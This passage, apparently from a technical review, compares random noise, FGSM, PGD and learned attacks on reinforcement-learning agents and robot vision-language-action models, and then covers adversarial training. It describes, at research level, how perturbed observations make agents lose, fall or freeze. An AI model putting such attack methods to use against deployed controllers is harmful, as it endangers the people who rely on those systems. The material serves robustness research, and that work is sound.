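Part of that length comes from the uniform brightening described earlier. The random part alone was only 6 to 14 times as long as the FGSM perturbation. Brightening the frame by β/2 changes a linear score by (β/2) Σᵢ wᵢ. This is zero if the positive and negative weights balance, but if they all had the same sign, brightening the frame by 0.025 would have 25 times the effect of FGSM with ε = 0.001. The change in brightness could therefore have caused much of the damage at β = 0.05.

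A more cautious conclusion is that FGSM's advantage was more than twelvefold, since noise 12 times as long as an effective FGSM perturbation did little harm, even with the help of the brightening. The experiment can't give an upper limit, because Kos and Song tested no FGSM budget below 0.001.

They also mapped the agent's choices around a single frame. One axis of the map followed the FGSM perturbation and the other a random direction at right angles to it. The map was fragmented, with small movements switching the agent back and forth between actions. It stayed fragmented even when they treated buttons with the same effect in Pong as one action. This suggests that a larger perturbation can undo a mistake that a smaller one caused.

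However, the method exaggerates the fragmentation. A3C picks its actions at random from learned probabilities, and Kos and Song coloured each point by the most common of seven picks. If the agent chooses one action with a probability of 55% and another with 45%, the second will be the most common pick about 39% of the time. Any region where two actions are almost equally likely will therefore look speckled, even if the probabilities change smoothly.

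Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that small uniform noise alone significantly reduced the scores of Atari agents. They trained DQN and PPO agents on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. They attribute the drop to the agents overfitting to perfectly clean pictures, because Atari frames contain none of the noise, lighting changes or partly hidden objects found in photographs.

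If every disturbance of a given size ruins an agent's play, the damage from FGSM at that size doesn't show that the gradient mattered. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore trained agents with uniform noise added to their observations and used only these hardened agents in their attack experiments. These agents tolerated noise better and played about as well on clean frames, so the researchers could attribute further damage to the direction of the perturbation.

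The usual control, which applies noise at the same ε to the same agent, is simpler and also shows how an ordinary agent would respond. Noise probably can't explain the results of Huang and colleagues at ε = 0.001, because Kos and Song's agent withstood noise of up to 0.02. When ε is several hundredths, noise could explain a good part of the damage to an agent trained only on clean frames.

### FGSM against PGD

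Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PGN*, ran both gradient attacks on DQN agents for four Atari games. They used FGSM with ε = 0.1 and PGD with 50 steps, perturbed every frame and averaged ten episodes. They also counted how often the agent chose the same action that it would have chosen without the attack:

| Game | Return without attack | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Actions unchanged, FGSM | Actions unchanged, PGD |
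|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 | −21 | 0.33% | 6.62% |
| MsPacman | 2,155 | 519 | 222 | 0.02% | 0% |
| Space Invaders | 719 | 258.5 | 179 | 1.15% | 0% |
| Qbert | 5,460 | 225 | 35 | 2.10% | 0% |

FGSM and PGD tie on Pong because both drive the agent to the lowest possible score, −21, as they also did for Ali and colleagues. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so −21 means the agent lost every point. PGD left more of the agent's actions unchanged than FGSM did, but those actions can't have mattered much, since the agent still failed to score.

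In the other three games, PGD left the agent with a lower return than FGSM did. On MsPacman, the agent kept 10% of its original return under PGD and 24% under FGSM. Both attacks changed practically every action, so PGD must have led the agent to choose worse actions, unless the gap is due to chance. That is hard to judge from ten episodes without a measure of spread.

The same experiment includes the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's output. It changed every action in both Pong and MsPacman, but the Pong agent still averaged −17.5, and the MsPacman agent's return was 982, nearly twice its return under FGSM. An attack that perturbs the input just enough to change the action will usually produce the agent's second choice, which in Pong may even move the paddle the same way as the first.

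Agents may earn lower returns under PGD because its perturbation is larger, not because it takes more steps. Li and colleagues report image quality as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, which gives the relative lengths of the perturbations. PGD's perturbation was about 1.4 times as long as FGSM's on MsPacman, 2.6 times on Space Invaders and 1.6 times on Qbert, the three games in which PGD did more harm. On Pong, its perturbation was slightly shorter.

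Equal ℓ∞ budgets would be unlikely to produce this pattern. FGSM normally changes every pixel by the full ε, so PGD's perturbation can be longer only if FGSM leaves many pixels unchanged, because their gradient is zero or they are already black or white. On Space Invaders, FGSM would have had to leave about six in seven pixels unchanged. The stated budget is also hard to reconcile with the reported image quality. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 allows a typical change of at most 0.1, but the quality reported for FGSM on Pong implies about 0.5. The results are consistent with PGD being the stronger attack, but we can't tell from them how much of its advantage came from recalculating the gradient.

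### Agents with only a few inputs

A benchmark from 2026 gives both attacks the same budgets and finds FGSM slightly stronger. Mohan and colleagues tested agents on LunarLander, a landing task with 8 inputs, and on a motorway driving task with 25. They used budgets of 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05, with 120 episodes at each. Their score is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the corresponding area without an attack, so 1 means no harm. For the agents that choose among a few actions, and have no defence, the results were:

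| Task and algorithm | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 |
| Driving, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 |
| Driving, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 |

This score averages over all the budgets, so it understates the damage at the largest one. If the landing DQN's return fell linearly as ε grew, it would have dropped by about 41% under FGSM and 30% under PGD at ε = 0.05.

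Mohan and colleagues suggest that a single step is enough to push the observation across a decision boundary. This explains why FGSM works but not why PGD's ten steps work less well. A likelier cause is that the steps in the benchmark's default PGD add up to only ε. If the benchmark used the optional random start, PGD would have only about 75% of FGSM's effect, even on a perfectly linear loss. Rerunning PGD with a larger step size would be an easy way to test this explanation.

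The results for the two PPO agents are weak evidence about the strength of either attack. The landing agent played poorly even without an attack, and both attacks raised its return. Its normal actions were often so bad that the changed ones had a negative cost in the earlier formula. The driving agent scored exactly 1.000 under every combination of attack and defence in the benchmark, including defences that greatly distort the observation. It may have chosen the same action whatever it observed.

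The benchmark has no random-noise attack, but one of its defences adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each observation after the attack. For the landing DQN, this noise lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.728 under FGSM and from 0.848 to 0.804 under PGD. On a linear score with 8 inputs, FGSM's advantage over random signs is at most a factor of √8, or about 2.8, so noise should be a more serious threat here than on images. The same noise lowered the driving DQN's scores by no more than 0.004.

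## How do they compare on robots and other controllers with continuous outputs?

On simulated robots, random noise usually reduces the agent's return only slightly, while the strongest gradient attacks eliminate most of it. The ranking of attacks between these extremes varies more than it does on images or in games. A many-step gradient attack with a poorly chosen loss may do no more harm than noise, and in some recent experiments it did less. Few studies of controllers test noise, FGSM and PGD at the same budget, so the evidence on noise and on FGSM comes mostly from different experiments.

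### Why the comparison is harder

Any perturbation changes a controller's command a little, so researchers usually measure the return instead of an attack success rate. The return depends on the physics of the task as well as the strength of the attack. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, point out that a robot can often make up for one altered command with a neighbouring one, and that a navigation task may have several good routes to the goal. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* contrasts open ground with a narrow bridge. On open ground, an attacker can hide almost everything from the agent and the agent can still recover, but the same disturbance makes crossing the bridge virtually impossible.

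Two similar attacks can therefore have very different results. In one task used by Zhang and colleagues, the agent earns a point for every time step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 1,000. One gradient-based attack left the return at 1,000, and another with the same budget cut it to 92. The two differed only in how the attacker had trained its estimate of each command's value.

Robots also tend to have few inputs, which reduces the advantage of a gradient step over random signs. The simulated robots below have 11, 17 and 376 inputs, so on a linear score that advantage is at most a factor of 3.3, 4.1 and 19.4 respectively.

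However, random noise becomes weaker relative to a consistent push over time. Suppose that the command responds almost linearly to the observation, with weights w, and that the attacker draws new random signs at every time step. Over T steps, the errors in the command typically add up to ε‖w‖₂√T, because pushes in opposite directions partly cancel. If the attacker instead pushes the command the same way every time, they add up to ε‖w‖₁T. With 11 equally weighted inputs, the consistent push is 3.3 times as effective after one step and 16.6 times after 25. A working controller corrects errors as they build up, so the real advantage is smaller, but the calculation shows why a consistent push matters more against a robot than against a classifier.

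Zhang and colleagues apply ε to normalised readings, which largely removes the problem of mismatched units. A budget of 0.075 standard deviations per reading means roughly the same thing for a joint angle as for a speed. Their budgets still vary widely between tasks. The budget for Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, is 1.5 standard deviations, 20 times the budget for a hopping robot.

### What the attacker aims at

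Zhang and colleagues tested five attacks on robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and gave all five the same ℓ∞ budget within each task. One was random noise. The other four were many-step gradient attacks with different losses, and none was FGSM.

The maximal action difference (MAD) attack described earlier is essentially PGD on the distance between the clean and perturbed commands. To escape the zero gradient at the clean observation, it adds Gaussian noise to the gradient at each step and then takes the signs. The justification for MAD is the bound described earlier, which limits the loss of return to a constant times the largest change in the distribution of actions. The constant is

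2 [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

where max|R| is the largest possible reward and γ, the discount factor, makes each later reward count slightly less than the one before. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, the constant is 19,802 times the largest reward. If rewards are never negative, the agent can't lose more than 100 times the largest reward in any case. The bound therefore adds information only when the two distributions of actions differ by less than about 0.5%. It gives an attacker a reason to increase the action distance, but it can't predict how much harm will follow.

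The critic-based attack uses the agent's own estimate Q of the value of a command. Starting from the true observation s⁰, it repeats the update

sᵏ⁺¹ = sᵏ − η · proj[∇ Q(s⁰, π(sᵏ))]

where η is the step size, proj keeps the result within the budget, and the gradient is with respect to sᵏ. The agent sees sᵏ, but Q judges the resulting command in the true situation s⁰. An earlier version by Pattanaik and co-authors used the gradient of Q(sᵏ, π(sᵏ)), which evaluates the command in the falsified situation. Zhang and colleagues found their correction more successful.

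PPO, the algorithm behind their main results, learns only V, the value of a situation, and not Q. For PPO agents, the critic-based attack therefore looks for an observation with a low V. This is a poor target because an observation with a low value doesn't necessarily lead the agent to choose a harmful action. The observation with the lowest value may be one in which the robot is toppling forward, and the agent will respond by putting a foot out to catch itself, which may be fairly harmless if the robot is actually upright.

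To avoid depending on the agent's critic, Zhang and colleagues proposed the robust Sarsa (RS) attack, in which the attacker trains its own Q. Sarsa is a standard method for learning the value of actions from recorded experience. The attacker runs the agent without interference, records what it does and earns, and fits Q by minimising

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ Σ max [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]²

The first sum makes the value of each command agree with the reward r that followed plus the value of the next command a′ in the next state s′. The second penalises sharp changes in Q between a and nearby commands â, using the worst case among them. Without this penalty, the attacker may follow the gradient to a command that scores low only because Q is inaccurate there.

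The penalty often makes a large difference. On a PPO agent controlling Hopper, a one-legged robot, the attack left a return of 2,757 without the penalty and 779 with it. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it left 2,225 without the penalty and 914 with it. But on Humanoid, the attack was stronger without the penalty, leaving a return of 716 compared with 1,036. The Hopper comparison is uncertain because the paper lists the budget for the same RS result as 0.05 in one table and 0.075 in another. If the attack ran at 0.05 without the penalty and 0.075 with it, part of the difference comes from the budget.

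The fifth attack combines the RS and MAD losses.

### Returns on simulated robots

These are the average returns of ordinary PPO agents over 50 episodes:

| Robot | Inputs | ε | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | RS and MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,799 | 1,505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,589 | 4,469 | 914 | 927 |
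| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 5,495 | 1,140 | 1,036 | 884 |

Random noise changed the return by −8%, −3% and +7%. The drop on Hopper is only about two standard errors, so the true effect may be smaller. The rise on Humanoid is probably due to chance. Returns there had a standard deviation of 1,074 without an attack and 87 under noise, which suggests that the robot happened to fall early in a few of the unattacked episodes.

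RS cut the return by 75% to 80% on all three robots. Its results varied little on Hopper, with a standard deviation of 33. An episode ends when Hopper falls, so the robot probably fell at about the same point every time, roughly a quarter of the way through a normal run.

MAD did far more harm than noise on Hopper and Humanoid but no more than noise on Walker2d. Walker2d's budget was large enough for a harmful perturbation, because RS found one. One possible reason for MAD's weak result is that its loss gives the same score to a push forwards and an equal push backwards. The attack may therefore push a leg forwards at one time step and backwards at the next, and these errors partly cancel, as random ones do. RS pushes in whichever direction leads to a lower value, so it may tend to keep pushing the same way. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

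The gap between noise and MAD also doesn't grow steadily with input dimension across the three robots. Humanoid has by far the most inputs and a very large gap, which fits the √d argument. But MAD easily beat noise on Hopper, which has 11 inputs, and not on Walker2d, which has 17.

RS has two advantages over noise besides its gradients. Its attacker needs recorded episodes with rewards, and Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of Q with different values of λ and kept the one that left the lowest return. The gap between noise and RS therefore reflects knowledge of the task as well as of the weights. MAD is a fairer comparison for noise because it uses only the policy.

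They also attacked agents trained with DDPG, an algorithm that does learn Q. For each robot they trained 11 agents and reported the one with the median return under its strongest attack, which guards against an unusually fragile or robust example:

| Task | ε | No attack | RS | Strongest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 | 606 | 606 |
| Balancing a pole | 0.3 | 1,000 | 92 | 92 |
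| Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 | 959 | 790 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot | 0.2 | 1,487 | 336 | 142 |
| Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 | −21.7 | −27.9 |

RS was the strongest attack in only two of the five tasks. Testing the Ant agent with RS alone would have overestimated the return it keeps at that budget by more than a factor of two. The comparison on Walker2d is less certain because returns varied by about 1,000 between episodes.

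### Attackers that plan ahead

All the attacks so far compute each perturbation as if it were the last. This is true even of RS, which accounts for future rewards, because its Q is trained on episodes without an attack and so estimates those rewards as if the agent will act normally from the next step on.

For a fixed agent, the best possible attack satisfies an equation from Zhang and colleagues' state-adversarial decision process, the formal model introduced at the start. Write Ṽ(s) for the return that the agent can expect from state s if the best attack continues to the end. Then

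Ṽ(s) = min over s′ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s′) Σ p(s″ | s, a) [R(s, a, s″) + γṼ(s″)]

where s′ is the false observation that the attacker chooses, the inner sum runs over the possible next states s″, and p gives their probabilities. Replacing Ṽ on the right with the ordinary value V gives the best attack that looks only one step ahead. The difference between the two is whether the attacker expects to strike again.

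Planning ahead can make an attack much more damaging. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 point per step for 100 steps. While it is upright, the attacker can make it stumble, which loses it 0.5 points, or lean, which loses it 0.1 points if it is then left to recover. While it is leaning, the attacker can make it fall, which ends the episode. An attacker who looks only one step ahead chooses the stumble every time because it takes away more points. This attacker never gets the chance to make the robot fall, and the robot finishes with 50 points. An attacker who plans makes the robot lean at the first step and fall at the second, so it finishes with about 1 point.

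Guo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own attack, because the best attacker might pass up the chance to cause a large immediate loss to lure the agents into a long-term trap. More PGD steps can't correct this weakness, because they only improve the solution to a one-step problem. Before Zhang and colleagues wrote, Lin and co-authors had built an attack that used a generative model to plan a sequence of perturbations that would lead an agent to a state of the attacker's choice.

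When there are only a few states, applying the equation above repeatedly finds the best attack exactly. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the damage with a problem with three states and two actions. The attacker makes the first state look like the second and the other two look like the first. The policy that is best without an attack then picks the wrong action every time and earns nothing. A policy that chooses each action with equal probability ignores the observation, so the attack can't affect it, and it earns an expected 50 points from any state.

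*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lets the attacker draw the perturbation from a probability distribution, so random noise is a permitted strategy. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a fixed agent, some deterministic attack is at least as good as any other. Noise therefore can't do more harm on average than the best attack within the same budget, but it can do more harm than PGD, which may be far from the best.

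A robot's readings can take infinitely many values, so an attacker can't list every state and every false observation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) instead trains a second network as the attacker. Ordinary reinforcement learning works for this because the agent is fixed and can be treated as part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's actions are perturbations, and its rewards are the agent's losses. The paper distinguishes this from earlier work in which the attacker controls another player in the same world, whose movements change the true state as well as what the victim observes.

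A learned attacker has to output one number for each input, which is much easier for 11 joint readings than for a stack of game frames. Training it also takes many episodes, and it may not find the best attack. But the gain can be large even in games, where the attack trained by He and co-authors left Breakout agents with far fewer points than FGSM did.

### Results since 2025

Duan and colleagues attacked simulated cars that steer around hazards, drive in circles or press buttons. The agents, trained with TRPO, output a speed and a steering angle. Every attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and the figures are average returns:

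| Task | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 100 steps | DAPGD, 50 steps | DAPGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.1 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 40.9 | 33.4 | 33.5 |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.5 | 8.4 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

FGSM did more harm than 50-step PGD in all three tasks. PGD needed 100 steps to match FGSM in two tasks and overtake it in the third. Fifty steps of 2/255 add up to almost four times the perturbation budget, so steps too small to reach the limit can't explain why 50-step PGD did less harm.

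The attack loss is a more likely cause. These agents draw each command at random from a distribution, and PGD was set up to increase the squared distance between one command drawn for the clean observation and another drawn for the perturbed one. While the perturbation is small, most of that distance comes from the random draws, so they also largely determine the direction of the gradient. PGD's many small steps therefore change direction and partly cancel out, whereas FGSM moves every input by the full ε in one step. EOTPGD, a variant of PGD that averages the gradient over several random draws, was stronger than ordinary PGD at 50 steps in all three tasks. On Goal, the agent's return under EOTPGD was 21.0.

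Duan and colleagues' own attack, DAPGD, removes the random draw by comparing the two distributions themselves. It uses the Bhattacharyya distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap:

−ln ∫ √(π(a | s + δ) π(a | s)) da

For Gaussian commands with a fixed spread Σ, DAPGD's formula reduces to ⅛ (μ′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ′ − μ), where μ and μ′ are the average commands for the clean and perturbed observations. This is a quarter of the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the MAD loss, so the two gradients have the same signs. MAD should therefore do about as well as DAPGD against agents of this kind, but it isn't among the paper's seven competing attacks.

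The projection step in the published pseudocode also has an error. It adds the clipped perturbation to the already perturbed observation, which would take the observation outside the budget. This may be only a misprint, but if the experiments used the same formula, DAPGD had a larger budget than the attacks it was compared with.

FGSM cut the return by 11% on Goal, 3% on Circle and 18% on Button. The tests include no random noise, so there is no way to know how much of each drop came from the direction of the perturbation and how much from its size.

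Guo and colleagues did include a matched baseline. In their experiments, a team of three or six agents chases prey, and each agent receives 16 or 30 numbers. They attacked up to three agents at a time with ε = 0.02, using either random signs or 20-step PGD. With three agents under attack, the average team returns were:

| Team size and training method | No attack | Random signs | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
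| 3, FACMAC | 194.7 | 180.6 | 189.2 |
| 3, MADDPG | 134.6 | 129.1 | 131.8 |
| 6, FACMAC | 311.6 | 306.8 | 307.0 |
| 6, MADDPG | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.8 |

Returns were lower under noise than under PGD in every row, and also in all eight comparisons with one or two attacked agents. Most of the gaps are small enough that each could be due to chance, but the first is more than three standard errors over 2,500 episodes. If the two attacks were equally strong, noise would produce the lower return in all twelve comparisons about once in 4,000 attempts.

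In the paper's measurements of how far each attack moved the agents' commands, the most common displacement for the three-agent FACMAC team was smaller under PGD than under random signs. PGD's loss consisted almost entirely of this displacement, so PGD failed to maximise its own objective. This suggests a problem in the optimisation rather than a loss that has little to do with return. Steps too small to reach the edge of the budget could explain the failure, since random signs always use the full budget.

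The full version of the attack, SAJA, also changes the agents' commands directly by up to 0.05. SAJA cut that team's return by 9.9%, while random signs applied to both the observations and the commands cut it by 9.0%, so very little of SAJA's effect depended on gradients.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares noise with MAD and with attacks guided by critics, but its main measure of harm is safety cost, a penalty for breaking the task's safety rules. In one task, six agents jointly operate simulated robotic hands. The table gives the average cost per episode with ε = 0.06 and three of the six agents under attack, so a higher number means more harm:

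| Training method | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Cost critic | MinMax-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 | 122.6 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.6 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 20.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 | 42.2 | 46.8 |

MinMax-C, one of the paper's own attacks, first chooses target commands for the attacked agents, assuming that the other agents will respond as helpfully as they can. It then uses PGD to find observations that make the attacked agents issue commands close to those targets.

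On the MACPO agents, noise nearly doubled the cost and had about the same effect as MinMax-C, given standard deviations of over 40. On the MAPPO-Lag agents, neither noise nor MAD caused any cost. One plausible reason is that the MACPO agents already broke the safety rules often, so almost any disturbance led to more violations, whereas the MAPPO-Lag agents stayed far enough from breaking them that only an attack aimed at unsafe behaviour could make them do so. Noise caused more cost than MAD in five of the twelve combinations of training method and number of attacked agents, less in four, and the same in three. This is less surprising than Guo and colleagues' result, because MAD seeks the largest change in the command, not the most dangerous one.

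The ranking also depends on which harm the experimenter measures. In attacks on three MAPPO-Lag agents, noise lowered the average return from 618.7 to 597.4, while MinMax-C raised it to 626.6. Noise seems the stronger attack if judged by return, but it caused no safety cost, whereas MinMax-C caused a safety cost of 21.4.

A larger budget (ε) didn't always make the attacks more effective in these experiments. With two or three WCMASAC agents under attack, the MinMax attacks caused the most cost at around ε = 0.06 and less at some larger budgets. The number of attacked agents may matter more. The paper's proven upper limit on the cost that a single step of the attack can add is proportional to ε and to the square of the number of attacked agents.

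*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* adjusts the size of the perturbation to the situation instead of always using the full budget. Its attacker learns to predict the return for each size, then looks for the largest size that preserves a chosen share α of the gap between the agent's normal return and its return under the strongest attack. In the bridge example, this means a strong attack on open ground and a weak one on the bridge. The authors tested it on HalfCheetah, a running robot, with a single gradient step under an ℓ2 budget of up to 0.3. As intended, a smaller α led to larger perturbations and lower returns. The main experiments use only this gradient step, so they don't show how much weaker random noise would have been.

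### Robot models that take images and instructions

Vision-language-action models, such as OpenVLA, control robots using camera images. These images have far more values than a set of joint readings, so by the √d rule, a gradient step has as large an advantage over random signs as it does on ordinary photographs. Some of these models also choose from discrete outputs, which are similar to a classifier's labels. OpenVLA picks each part of a command from 256 possible values, so an attacker can try to change its choice with the same cross-entropy loss used against a classifier.

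*FreezeVLA* (2025) tests whether a perturbed image can make a robot stop acting and ignore its instructions. An attack counts as successful only if the robot freezes. On three models, the mean success rates were:

| Attack | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |

Noise was the weaker attack on all three, but PGD was also weak. Attacks that optimised the image over many instructions did far better. This suggests that PGD's perturbations were fitted too closely to particular wording, so the robot started moving again when the instruction changed. More steps on the same instruction wouldn't fix this and might make it worse.

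Freezing the robot is also a much narrower aim than making it fail. If a perturbation makes the robot drop a cup, the task has failed, but the attack counts as unsuccessful. A low freezing rate is therefore no evidence that the robot still does its job. Noise is at a particular disadvantage on this measure because it can freeze the robot only by accident.

*ADVLA*, the paper described earlier that attacks OpenVLA's vision encoder, measures how often the robot fails its task. Under random noise, the failure rate stayed between 24% and 25% as the budget rose from 2/255 to 8/255. The robot would probably have failed most of these tasks without an attack, because if noise were causing the failures, four times as much noise should have caused more of them. With 500 trials, a failure rate near 25% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so a one-point difference between budgets could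 easily be due to chance.

Gradient attacks on a closely related model had a far larger effect than noise. In Trinh and co-authors' tests, described earlier, ten-step PGD raised OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate from 3.5% to 81.8%. Because the two studies used different versions of the model, it's better to compare how much each attack raised the failure rate above normal than to compare the failure rates directly. Noise seems to have barely raised it.

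## What changes when a network has been trained to resist attack?

Training a network on PGD perturbations usually protects it against FGSM and random noise as well. Training it on FGSM perturbations often protects it against FGSM but leaves it vulnerable to PGD, and in the worst cases PGD fools the network on every input. Training on noise protects against gradient attacks only if the noise is much larger than the gradient perturbation. The main exceptions are agents attacked with very small perturbation budgets, where FGSM and PGD find nearly the same perturbation.

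### How adversarial training works and what it costs

Adversarial training attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway:

```
for each batch of images x with labels y:
    δ = attack(x, y, θ)       # noise, FGSM or PGD on the current weights
    change θ to lower J(θ, x + δ, y)
```

Mądry and colleagues described the goal as a problem with two levels:

min over θ of E[ max over permitted δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

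The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the permitted perturbation with the highest loss, and training solves the outer problem by choosing weights that make that loss small. If the attack finds the maximum, a small loss there means the loss is small for every permitted perturbation, including FGSM's and any random noise within the budget. Training against FGSM lowers the loss at only one permitted perturbation, which protects against the others only if the loss is close to linear.

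An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes per image. FGSM training adds about three more, which doubles the computation, while PGD training with K steps multiplies the ordinary amount by K + 1. With seven steps, PGD training takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, or nearly six times if the code skips the weight gradients during the attack. Many researchers have tried to make FGSM training work because it takes so much less computation than PGD training.

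### One-step training on large photographs

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to Inception v3, the ImageNet classifier they had attacked before. They replaced half of each batch of 32 photographs with perturbed versions. They chose the perturbation budget ε at random for each image, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that ε. To make the perturbations, they used a variant of FGSM that takes one step towards the class the network considers least likely, instead of one step away from the correct class.

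They then tested the network with this attack and with two many-step attacks, one aimed at the least likely class and the other (the basic iterative method) moving away from the correct class. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ε on the 0-to-255 scale:

| Test attack | Training | ε = 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | ordinary | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
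| One step, least likely class | one-step | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Many steps, least likely class | ordinary | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Many steps, least likely class | one-step | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Many steps, away from correct class | ordinary | 31.4 | 28.1 | 26.4 | 25.9 |
| Many steps, away from correct class | one-step | 30.0 | 25.2 | 23.5 | 23.2 |

The network trained to resist attack scored 77.6% on clean photographs and was almost as accurate under the one-step attack. The training barely improved accuracy under the many-step attacks, and the network did slightly worse than the ordinary one under the basic iterative method at every perturbation budget.

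Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on many-step attacks, but the network didn't become robust and lost accuracy on clean images. They suspected it was too small. A year later, Mądry and colleagues succeeded with PGD training on much smaller images, and found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones. Under the strongest white-box attacks in their tests, their best networks were still more than 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

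### Label leaking

Networks trained on FGSM images can be more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, an effect Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. They define a label as leaked if the network classifies the image correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it didn't. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, and its single step produces a simple pattern that depends on that label. A network trained on many such patterns can learn to recognise the label from the pattern.

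The label leaking disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label or took many steps, both of which make its pattern less predictable. The FGSM-trained digit classifier from the original FGSM paper also turned out to leak labels, at most 79 in 10,000 test images. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than this.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes this explanation, because its networks showed the same rise in accuracy when the attack didn't use true labels. It compared the loss gradient at a clean image with the gradient at the perturbed one. After one-step training, the two were slightly negatively correlated for ε between about 1 and 3, so moving further in the FGSM direction lowered the loss. A network can therefore do well under FGSM without recognising any pattern, because the step is no longer harmful.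 Both effects may occur, and both make FGSM a poor test for a network trained on it.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The extreme form of this failure is called catastrophic overfitting. *Fast is better than free* (2020) introduced the term and defines it as a sudden drop in PGD accuracy to 0% on the training data. An overfitted network normally does well on its training images and badly on new ones. Here the network fails even on its training images, because it has overfitted to the attack used in training.

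The collapse seems to happen in four stages:

1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear over a distance of ε. FGSM finds perturbations almost as harmful as PGD's, and training on them raises accuracy under both attacks.
2. The loss begins to bend within that distance. The full FGSM step passes the most harmful region and ends where the loss is lower.
3. The network now trains on perturbations that barely harm it. Its training loss looks excellent, and nothing discourages the bend, because training never tests the points in between.
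4. PGD, which takes smaller steps, finds those points. Accuracy under PGD falls to almost nothing while accuracy under FGSM stays high.

A simple loss function shows how the last two stages are possible. Let t be the fraction of the FGSM step that the attacker takes, and suppose that the loss at t is L = 4t(1 − t). The loss is zero both at the clean image and after the full step, so FGSM training has no loss left to reduce. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches a loss of 0.75 after one step and 1 after two, at t = 0.5, where the gradient is zero and the attack stops.

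The attack used in training can determine whether a network gains any robustness at all. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without early stopping gave an adversarial accuracy of 0.00%, while training on ten-step PGD gave 50.48%.

*Fast is better than free* reports that FGSM training can work if each perturbation starts from a random point and the step size is moderate. Starting from zero or taking too large a step makes a collapse more likely, and the learning-rate schedule or the number of passes through the data can also contribute. As a safeguard that takes little compute, the paper suggests measuring accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping training when that accuracy drops.

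But *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that the random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from about the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

### Why does the random start help?

One hypothesis was that a random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* tested this with a modified version of PGD training. The modified version did just as well as the ordinary one (50.64% accuracy), so the paper concluded that variety isn't crucial.

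The paper's own explanation is that the random start makes perturbations shorter. Each value starts at a random point between −ε and ε, moves by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign and is then clipped back to that range. Half of the values end up at the limit, and the other half between zero and the limit. The mean squared change is two thirds of FGSM's, so the perturbation is typically about 82% as long. The loss is closer to linear over this shorter distance, which makes the single gradient more reliable. The paper found that training collapsed again at a large enough ε, where even the shorter perturbation is too long. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that FGSM training with a step of only 4/255 didn't collapse, which supports this explanation.

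*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that the random start helps the network recover after a collapse has begun. In its experiment, one network trained on FGSM without a random start and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever training began to fail. This network collapsed and recovered several times but ended up robust, whereas training with a random start and no PGD failed after about 15,000 batches. The experiment shows that the random start isn't necessary, but it doesn't rule out the explanation based on length, because a few batches of PGD also correct the bend in the loss.

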